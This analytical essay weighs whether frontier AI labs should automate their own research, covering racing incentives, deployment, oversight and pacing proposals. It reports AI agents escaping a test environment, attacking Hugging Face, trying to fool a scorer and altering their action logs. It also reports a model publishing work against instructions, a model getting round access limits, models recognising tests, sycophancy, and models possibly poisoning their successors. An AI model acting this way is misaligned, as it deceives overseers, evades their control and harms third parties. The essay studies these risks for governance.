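In the second row, the lab gets as many checks as it would today, and they cover the same three years' worth of progress. But this all happens in under seven months, leaving very little time for people to notice a problem the checks missed or for a government to react. In the third row, AI speeds up the checks as much as the rest of the research, and the lead allows ten times as many checks. The argument from a lead therefore depends heavily on whether AI can do safety work as fast as it does everything else.

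The table assumes that the rival gets no help from the leader, but Sutskever told Patel that when one company releases a breakthrough, the others will learn that something different is possible and try to work out how it was done. A lab that released nothing could hide its breakthrough for longer, which is a real advantage of having no products. But Sutskever also thinks it most likely that several very powerful AIs will appear at roughly the same time. If he is right, the leader may never be far enough ahead to stop for long.

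A lab also needs a lead before it can use one. In November 2025, Sutskever thought it would take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person, and FutureSearch expects SSI to have a frontier-class model around April 2031. OpenAI's target is three years earlier. SSI would be ahead only if Sutskever is right that the other companies' methods will "go some distance and then peter out". The argument is stronger for a lab already at the frontier.

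There is some evidence that such a lab would use its lead. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, which it says came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It paused because an agent had escaped from its training environment, so the pause was a response to a failure rather than a planned check.

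### If every lab reasons this way

The premise that somebody will close the loop anyway does most of the work in the whole argument. Suppose a careful lab thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of the system it builds, and that a careless rival would have a 30% chance. If the rival is certain to build one, the careful lab can reduce the danger by getting there first. But if the careful lab stays out, perhaps the rival won't build one either. Going first reduces the overall danger only if

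p × 30% > 10%

where p is the chance that the rival would build the system if the careful lab stayed out. So p has to be above a third.

The condition gets stricter if racing makes the careful lab less careful. If haste doubles its risk to 20%, p has to be above two-thirds. If the lab also has only an even chance of finishing first, the risk of joining the race is the average of 20% and 30%, or 25%, and p has to be above 83%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the benefits of AI, but it shows that the argument for racing can depend on being very confident about what other people will do.

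The main objection is that the rival can make the same calculation about the first lab. Each lab may sincerely believe that it is the careful one. Each then speeds up because the other might get there first, and takes the other's speed as proof that somebody will do it anyway. If both labs really had a 20% risk of disaster and haste raised it to 30%, they would have created a higher risk that neither wanted.

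Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, thinks something like this is happening. In an interview reported in Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, he said that the heads of the leading companies fear that whichever rival gets there first could become a dictator. He puts the chance of the present course ending in catastrophe, such as human extinction, at about 70%. If he is right about their motives, a lab that gave up products would still be in the race, because the companies aren't competing mainly for customers.

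The history of these companies gives the objection some force. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that was supposed to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and Sutskever joined it for that reason. When he lost confidence in how it was run, he started another company that plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible.

Supporters can reply that staying out doesn't stop anyone else. OpenAI has announced a date and is spending tens of billions of dollars a year, and it probably wouldn't give up because a smaller, more careful lab decided not to compete. For that smaller lab, p is close to 1. But a lab big enough to win the race is probably also big enough to change what its rivals do, so it can't treat p as independent of its own choices.

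A second reply is that frontier labs are in the best position to negotiate an end to the race. Sutskever predicts that as AI comes to feel more powerful, companies will become "much more paranoid", fierce competitors will work together on safety, and governments will want to step in. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. Constantin reports that they want all the leading labs to accept shared limits on its capabilities, so that cautious labs don't fall behind. They didn't say who would check that labs obeyed the limits, or what would happen to a lab that broke them.

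This reply is better than the first, but it changes what a careful lab should aim for. If the leading labs could reach and keep such an agreement, the claim that somebody will close the loop anyway would no longer be true, and a careful lab would have much less reason to hurry. Until they do, each lab that speeds up gives the others another reason not to sign.

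## The case for products and external deployment

A lab that keeps its best systems for its own research earns nothing from them and doesn't find out what happens when other people use them. Outsiders can't see what the systems can do or prepare for them. Supporters of external deployment think these losses matter more than the chips and staff that a lab would save by giving up its products.

The argument depends on the kind of product:

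- Consumer features, such as a chatbot's personality or its memory of past conversations, reach the most people. They can teach a lab a lot about how AI affects ordinary users, but they do little for AI research.
- Business services, such as coding agents, bring in large contracts, and a lab's own researchers can use the same agents.
- Developer access lets outsiders build their own software on a model. Independent scientists can use it to test the model, but rivals can use it to study the model too.

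### How revenue buys compute

Products can also fund the research, because revenue from better models pays for the next ones. This economic feedback loop can run through the whole economy or through a single AI company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that individual companies already benefit from it.

The economic loop changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, because chips that a lab buys with its own earnings no longer count as an outside input. In their model, progress accelerates if the strengths of three loops add up to more than 1:

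- the research loop, in which better models find better algorithms
- the loop in which better models pay for training compute and data
- the loop in which better models pay for experiments and for running AI researchers

If each ECI point raises a lab's research effort by 9%, and r is 1, the research loop has a strength of about 0.6, and the other two loops would have to supply the remaining 0.4. If each point raises research effort by 3% instead, they would have to supply 0.8. A lab whose models earn nothing has only the research loop, unless investors buy it more chips as its models improve.

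Nobody has measured how strong the economic loops are, and Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their estimate. Because these loops are slower than the research loop, they matter most if the process takes many years. If an explosion took 17 months, as in Chan and colleagues' example, much of the revenue would arrive too late to affect it.

### What customers already pay for

The best figures come from the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 for its stock market listing. A company is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus, so these figures are more reliable than press leaks. The first three rows of the table come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and the last row is calculated from them.

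| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Spending on compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Share of operating costs covered by revenue | 36% | 96% |

*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a headline net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, of which $72.4 billion is an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors can swap for shares, and when the company became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss.

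Revenue from customers now covers nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs, including research. So the general finding that labs rely more on investment than on revenue no longer holds for Anthropic's day-to-day spending, though it may still hold for its expansion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, or about 17 years of revenue at the April–June rate. To meet them, Anthropic needs either much more growth or much more money from investors.

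Investors also judge a lab by its sales. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed part of its finances. A lab with customers still has to please its investors, but it can show them sales instead of a more capable system.

This evidence supports business services better than consumer features. Much of Anthropic's growth came from companies that use Claude to write software and do office work. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. Many customers pay for each token, so their payments rise with the compute they use. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, so the heaviest users may cost a lab more than they pay.

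OpenAI's finances are harder to assess because it has postponed its listing until 2027 and hasn't had to publish a prospectus. Outsiders can't check Epoch AI's figure of about $50 billion for OpenAI's compute in 2026, or press reports about its revenue, against published accounts.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to close the research loop, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic doesn't treat products as an alternative to this plan. Products compete with automated research for chips, but product revenue also pays for most of Anthropic's chips.

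### Failures that appear only in wide use

The second argument for products is that a lab learns things from them that its own tests miss. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes how the company came to this view. OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump to human-level AI, so it treated its early systems with exaggerated caution and at first withheld GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to release the current one, watch what goes wrong and fix it. It calls this *iterative deployment*.

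The policy had a good test in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had passed the company's automated tests, and people in a small trial had liked it. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it on Monday.

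Wide use revealed a failure that the tests had missed. It also showed OpenAI how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which a lab without consumer products would have had little chance to learn.

But the product probably also helped cause the failure. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company thinks this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users were happy. It later called this the wrong decision. It could have avoided the problem by listening to its own staff.

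Iterative deployment also relies on each system being fairly similar to the next. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. They would be even less useful in an intelligence explosion. If research ran ten times faster, the three days OpenAI took to start withdrawing its GPT-4o update would allow a month of progress at today's pace, which is manageable. A harm that takes a year to appear, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, would appear only after ten years' worth of progress.

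According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, worried instead that the statement subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that rule, a lab would release a system whenever its tests were too weak to find the danger. The GPT-4o update is a mild example, since OpenAI had no test for flattery before launching it.

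### What outsiders can see

OpenAI has also argued that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that people contribute more to the debate once they have used it. A school can't plan for a system it has never heard of, and a software company can't easily prepare for an unknown system that finds security flaws. The argument is strongest for consumer products, because they reach people who would never read a technical report.

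Labs already keep some systems to themselves for a while. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), says OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues found only a few such cases because labs publish so little about internal use. If research ran ten times faster, a six-month delay would leave the public five years behind, measured at today's pace.

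Stix and colleagues expect labs to keep more of their AI systems internal in future. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a system that could do their job might be worth more inside the company than on the market. A lab might also stop selling such a system to keep it away from competitors. Field and colleagues found that many AI researchers agree. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such systems internal and a fifth expected a public release.

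Internal systems may also be less safe. Companies have good reasons to fix a model before customers see it, since failures damage their reputation, but Stix and colleagues think these reasons are weaker for internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that labs often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal research agent might also have permission to change code or start training runs.

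The law doesn't yet make up for the missing information. Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026:

- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to send regulators a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every quarter. Labs must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.
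- The EU's AI Act seems to cover systems that a company uses itself, but it requires the most detailed reports only when a model goes on the market.
- A proposed US federal law would forbid the release of a system that broke its rules, but it has no way to enforce them on a system that never leaves the company.

A lab could assess a system in January and change it every day in February. If it judged each change too small to report, regulators might hear nothing until the next quarterly summary. They would have to trust the lab, because neither state law gives them an independent way to check.

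When a company releases a system, users, scientists, journalists and competitors all look for problems in it, whatever the company discloses. But they see only what the lab has released. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues expects labs to keep their largest models to themselves and sell cheaper ones distilled from them. Outsiders could then use a lab's products every day and still know very little about its best system.

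### What products cost a lab

The most direct drawback of serving customers is that it takes compute away from experiments. Participants in ten of the interviews said limited compute would push labs to keep research systems internal. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. By comparison, Anthropic earned about $1.80 for each dollar it spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

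If the guess about salaries is right, research is a much better use of chips than serving customers, but it is only one person's guess. Serving customers also brings in revenue that a lab can use to pay its suppliers. The return on research is measured in the salaries of people the lab was never going to hire, so it frees up no cash. A lab needs a lot of cash to ignore this difference, even for a few years.

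Internal research has overheads too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models during research takes roughly 20% as much compute as the monitored use itself. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, and delayed other work for longer, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A lab that stopped serving customers would free a lot of chips, but it would still need some of them to monitor its own models.

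Releases can also help rivals, which participants in 12 of the interviews gave as a reason to keep models internal. But keeping a model internal doesn't always protect a lab's ideas. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that invented a training method for the NanoGPT speedrun and, against its instructions, posted it publicly. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other speedrun participants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cited it. Customers who only send questions to a model don't see how the lab trained it, although they can use its answers to train a model of their own.

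Misuse is a stronger reason to hold some systems back. A model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws would be very useful to criminals, and a lab can't be sure that its safeguards will stop all of them. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI has further layers of protection.

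Critics also say that product schedules leave too little time for testing. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year. At the time, OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress and rarely to stop a launch, though it has since promised to let such problems block one. The company doesn't blame a deadline for the flattering update, but it had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. A lab that often releases small changes may get used to treating them as harmless.

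A research-only lab could still rush, even without launch dates. If it were trying to finish before a rival, it would want to start using each new system to develop the next as soon as possible. It would also have no customers to notice if it skipped a test.

### Learning without a mass product

A restricted release gives labs an option between secrecy and a mass product, and Astra is the clearest example. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI planned to offer the general model widely but to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities at first. People who defend computer systems would get access later through a separate programme.

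This plan keeps most of the income and gives defenders some time to prepare, but it has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Fortune (2026) reports that the company considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue, so it will have a financial reason to widen access as soon as it can.

Anthropic moved closer to keeping the research loop to itself when it limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Customers could still use the model's other abilities, but independent scientists such as Kirgis and colleagues couldn't measure the one that matters most for a closed loop. A restriction that makes misuse harder can therefore also keep outsiders from seeing a lab's progress.

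Internal use can supply some of the learning. In 2026, OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff a model that could work alone for long periods. The model behaved in ways the company's tests hadn't predicted, including getting round restrictions on its access. OpenAI paused its use, turned the failures into new tests, improved the monitoring and restored limited access. The company says this reinforced the value of iterative deployment, but the model was still internal, so OpenAI didn't need customers to learn this.

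A lab's staff are not much like the public, though. They could discover that an agent breaks rules during a long research task, but probably not how a lonely teenager uses a chatbot. This may not matter much if the lab intends to build only research agents, but if it intends to release a superintelligence at the end, it would have missed years of experience with the people the system would affect.

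Small groups also miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, a trial with 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of showing the problem even once, while ten million conversations would show it about 100 times. But the main difficulty with GPT-4o was that the trial users liked the flattery and OpenAI had no measure that counted it as a fault. A bigger trial with the same measures might have made the company even more confident.

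OpenAI has since said it will let some users volunteer to test new versions before launch. Outside specialists, such as evaluators embedded in the company, could do similar work on systems that a lab doesn't plan to sell. They would be better than ordinary users at finding some dangers, and a lab could give them the full internal version, but they couldn't show how millions of people would respond to the system.

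Published reports would do more for visibility. Stix and colleagues want labs to describe each highly advanced system's abilities and safeguards in a report before using the system internally, and to share the report with selected staff and government agencies. Officials would then know about systems that had not appeared in any product. But a confidential report doesn't help the public adjust, and, as in Kwon and Casper's criticism of the quarterly summaries, somebody independent has to be able to check what the lab writes.

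Of these methods, only restricted sales to businesses bring in much money. About 250 organisations spend $10 million or more a year with Anthropic. Serving only them would bring in at least $2.5 billion a year and take far fewer chips than serving everyone. But Anthropic spent more than three times that on compute in six months, so a lab that wanted to stay at the frontier this way would probably still need rich backers.

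OpenAI mentions another option for systems that are too dangerous to release, which is to keep the AI and sell what it develops. A lab that put research first could license a new drug or a better battery. Buyers could test these products in the usual way, and people would get some of the benefits early, but they would learn almost nothing about the system that designed the products.

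## The case against building toward superintelligence this way

A lab that kept its AI to itself and sold only the drugs and batteries the AI designed would still be building toward superintelligence. Some people think no lab, however careful, should do this by closing the research loop. Ord gives several reasons in his paper on the growth models and says they might justify laws or company policies restricting the loop. Chan and colleagues describe most of the same dangers, but they ask governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion and develop ways to constrain it rather than forbid it.

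### Losing the ability to check the work

As AI takes over research, people lose chances to notice problems and the skill to recognise them. A researcher who runs her own experiments sees odd results. If she reads only an agent's summary, she sees only what the agent included, and after a few years she may no longer know what an odd result looks like. She could ask another AI to check the work, but Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and recent models have become harder to oversee.

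*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that AI agents could write far more than human reviewers could read. If 10,000 agents each wrote 1,000 tokens per second, they would produce about a trillion tokens a day, while a thousand full-time reviewers could read about 100 million words a day. The agents would therefore write roughly 10,000 times as much as the reviewers could read, and Lermen expects this ratio to reach a million by 2030 as labs add chips.

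The assumed writing speed is very high. Models wrote about 17 tokens per second in the RE-Bench runs that Chan and colleagues used to estimate the size of an automated workforce. At that rate, 10,000 agents would write only about 150 times what the reviewers could read. But Anthropic already runs three times that many agents, so people would still miss nearly everything.

A lab could check a sample of sessions, much as managers read only some of what their staff write, but this would catch common faults more reliably than rare ones. If reviewers read one session in 10,000, they would see about ten examples of a bad habit that appears in 100,000 sessions, but they would almost certainly miss a single harmful change to the code that trains the next model. Lermen also expects reviewers to check less carefully once the first few rounds look fine, as people do with other automated systems.

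Automated monitors could read everything, including the reasoning models write out as they work. But models don't always write down the reasoning behind their actions. An agent trying to make AI more efficient might also replace readable reasoning with something people can't follow.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence of how well a leading lab monitors its own agents. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible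 until 20 July.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also tried to alter the records of their actions, a serious problem for any reviewer who relies on those records.

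This case was unusual because the agents lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, their task was hacking, and some of the problems may have been impossible to solve. An agent looking for better training methods would have less reason to break into another company. But it too might work for long periods to maximise a score that it had no honest way of raising.

Outside review was also limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the activity leading up to the attack began in May. OpenAI admits it could have responded sooner to some early signals and says it has improved its monitoring. But researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

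### Flaws passed to successors

In a closed loop, each model helps write the next one's training data, choose its tests and judge the results. Flaws can therefore pass from one model to the next without anyone intending it. For example, a model that pursues high scores at the expense of doing the task properly might write training tasks that reward the next model for doing the same.

Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AI systems (those whose goals conflict with what people want) could deliberately "poison" the development of their successors. Ord points out that a single such system could corrupt every system after it.

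Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody catches. If later models always inherit such flaws, there is a 40% chance that the tenth generation has at least one. The lab could reduce this chance by having people, or an older model it trusts, examine each new model.

Lermen doubts that such tests are reliable, because models can often detect when they are being tested. Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview had recognised the test in 29% of test transcripts, though the model mentioned this in only about 1%. When Anthropic suppressed those internal signals, the model behaved somewhat worse, which suggests that ordinary tests can make a model look better than it is. But the findings also show that researchers can sometimes detect that a model has recognised a test even when it doesn't mention it.

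There is less evidence for inherited sabotage than for poor oversight. Chan and colleagues use the Hugging Face incident as an example of agents escaping containment, but give no example of an AI corrupting its successor. Opponents of the loop don't want to wait for one, because the first serious case might be impossible to undo. Labs can currently retrain a faulty model or restore an earlier one. Lermen argues that a misaligned system far more capable than people might stop them from doing either.

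### Too little time to learn or prepare

Ord also worries that each new model would be a much larger jump from the last, so society couldn't learn from the systems in between. If a lab releases a model every six months and research runs ten times faster, each model is five years ahead of the one before, measured at today's pace. By METR's measure, that is a bigger jump than from the models before ChatGPT to GPT-5. The lab could release smaller improvements more often, but a model released after every six months' worth of progress would be the latest for only about 18 days.

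One reply, from Chan and colleagues, is that AI could become superhuman at hacking and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. This seems plausible, since AI has improved fastest at work that a program can check. But people would also have to recognize the warning and act on it. The Hugging Face incident was a fairly clear warning, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but another of its agents escaped from a training environment in September.

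Some defences would also take longer to deploy than the threats they counter. In cybersecurity, AI could speed up both attack and defence, but organisations would need time to install the fixes. Chan and colleagues think biological threats are harder to defend against, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

For example, suppose it takes a year to design a virus, a year to design a vaccine against it, and another year to make and distribute the vaccine. If AI cuts each design time to a month, protection arrives 13 months after the virus instead of 24, but an attacker could design 13 more viruses in that time, compared with two before. The defenders would fall behind even though AI had sped up design equally for both sides.

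Laws have the same problem, because each quarterly report to a regulator could cover progress that would take years at today's pace. Lawmakers could prepare rules in advance, but they would have to do so without knowing which dangers would come first.

### Who would hold the power

If a small lead in time became a large lead in capability, whoever had the best AI could gain a lot of power. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else.

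Someone who wants to seize a country today needs help from soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse. Chan and colleagues say that if important state functions were automated, fewer people might need to cooperate. They cite a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. People with secret access to a very capable system might also use it to manipulate important decision-makers. A careful lab could refuse to help with any of this, but its own staff might misuse the system, or a government might take it over.

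An intelligence explosion could turn one country's modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare. A rival that expected this might threaten or attack the leading country before the lead became decisive. The lab's good intentions would do little to reassure the rival, because it couldn't be sure of them or of what the lab's government would do.

The main reply is that AI capabilities may spread quickly enough to keep power balanced. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones. Three of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that labs could keep an advantage for long, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and other teams make the same discoveries.

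This is reassuring at today's pace, but much faster research at the leading lab would turn even a four-month delay into a large gap in capability. Faster spread would reduce that gap, but it would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities. Chan and colleagues think stability could improve in areas where new capabilities help defenders more than attackers, so the effect of faster spread depends heavily on which capabilities spread.

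### What 25 researchers thought

Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers about these risks, and 20 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits.

In 18 of the interviews, participants said automating AI research would amplify other AI risks. In 17, they worried that society wouldn't adapt in time. The study's summary also lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but it appears in only six interviews in the detailed results.

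The interviewees split over full automation much as they did over explosive growth, with academics more often expecting major obstacles. They were also divided on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers if an AI system crossed them. Even supporters thought red lines would be difficult to define and enforce. One critic thought little might happen when AI crossed such a line, in which case a ban would have blocked useful progress. Almost everyone favoured more transparency.

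These numbers don't represent the views of AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues chose many participants for their work on self-improving AI, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. One author sorted the answers into themes, Claude did some of the classification, and no second person independently checked the themes. Someone can also consider automated research very dangerous and still want a particular lab to do it, and some of the interviewees work at companies that are trying to automate research.

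### The case for a halt

MIRI goes much further than the researchers who want more transparency. MIRI (2026) considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's proposal to stop work on more capable AI before it can automate AI research.

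Scher and colleagues argue that developers don't know how to give an AI a particular goal. Training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, and nobody can read the result well enough to predict how the model will behave in a new situation. Developers still can't stop today's models from cheating on tasks or producing forbidden answers. Scher and colleagues expect harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a mistake.

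They also argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks. But nuclear engineers can base many of their estimates on records of equipment failures, while the AI figures are opinions about something that has never happened. That is a reason to distrust the exact percentage, but not to assume the risk is small.

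Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and restricts research toward superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips and monitor their use. DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025, used about four times the limit, so the ban would cover new models well below today's frontier. People could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until researchers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

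Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would have serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. The agreement could also give authoritarian governments new opportunities, although Scher and colleagues think the present course is worse in that respect. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

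### What a delay would cost

The strongest moral objection to a halt is that people would die waiting for cures. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring some of those cures years or decades sooner.

The objection depends on how much delay would reduce the chance of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of roughly eight billion. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths, or 0.075% of the population. On this rough calculation, which counts only those lives, a year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

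A 30-year halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 2.25 percentage points to be worth it. If superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths, the halt would have to reduce the risk by more than 11 points, so even removing a 10% risk of extinction wouldn't justify it by this calculation. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strongly favour caution. It also assumes that nothing else would prevent those deaths during the delay.

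That last assumption is closer to the truth for MIRI's halt than for a refusal to close the loop. If labs kept people in charge of research, AI would still improve and some of the cures would still arrive, but later. Fewer people would die from this delay than from a halt, but some of the dangers that worry MIRI would remain, because labs could still reach superintelligence, though more slowly.

### If only the careful labs stop

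A halt by careful labs alone might also let others overtake them. Scher and colleagues largely accept this. They estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Their answer is a global halt, which no lab can impose alone. A lab that agreed with them could still campaign for a global agreement and refuse to close the loop. It would avoid adding to the danger, and its refusal might make the warning more credible. But governments might listen to it less once its models had fallen behind.

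## The case for going ahead only under conditions

As a middle course between racing and stopping, a lab can keep automating its research but limit how fast it goes and let outsiders check its work. Leading figures at OpenAI and Anthropic now say they want all frontier labs to do this, which they call "pacing".

### What the labs propose

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Willison's weblog, the letter has 1,324 signatures, including Amodei's, Clark's, Pachocki's and Sutskever's.

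The letter asks for less than its title suggests. The tools it asks for are meant for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026), and it doesn't call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but its statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

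By September, two of the signatories were more urgent. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until all labs have to meet the same safety standards. But he also says OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. His main reason for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need capable AI to protect computer systems from other AI.

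Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage if it were more capable. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

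- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify them.

In a second essay on 30 November, he added principles for a law, including a "speed limit" on self-improvement.

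### How each condition would work

Chan and colleagues would start by having labs report to governments and auditors. The reports would cover how much research AI does and how fast it progresses, how labs decide to give research agents wider use, where those agents take part in high-stakes decisions, and what incidents they cause. The reports could also trigger other conditions, such as a rule requiring outside approval for any wider use of agents once AI "leads" half of a lab's research. Anthropic already publishes such a figure, but its own models made the ratings behind it, so a rule like this would need someone else to make them.

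Embedded evaluators could check whether the reports are true. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying they could see "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a lab follows the practices it claims to. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Chan and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants. Those officials have a regulator's authority, but METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic redacted parts of its report.

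Amodei's proposed speed limit would require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. People would use the time to study the new model, and a government agency could extend the wait. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that he would allow narrow exceptions for safety and alignment work.

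A 90-day wait would cap the loop at about four generations a year. By Ord's argument, this cap would rule out growth to infinity by a fixed date, but it wouldn't limit how much each generation improves on the last.

The lab could keep working with its previous model during the wait, so the time it loses depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model would make research 30% faster, the lab takes 90 days to do what it could have done in 69, and loses about three weeks. If the new model would make research ten times faster, the lab could have done the same work in nine days, and loses 81. The limit therefore delays research only a little while models improve gradually, but a great deal in an intelligence explosion, which is when its supporters most want it.

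But if the rule covers only large gains in capability, a lab could get around it by releasing many small ones. It could also improve the tools and prompts around an old model, as AIDE² did, without training a new one.

Chan and colleagues suggest another limit that would close some of these gaps, a cap on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. A regulator might allow four ECI points a quarter, which is roughly the recent pace, and a lab that overshot would have to wait before using the model. The cap would have to restrict use rather than training, because a lab learns a model's score only after training it. A lab could also stay under the cap with a model that was excellent at AI research but ordinary on the benchmarks behind the index.

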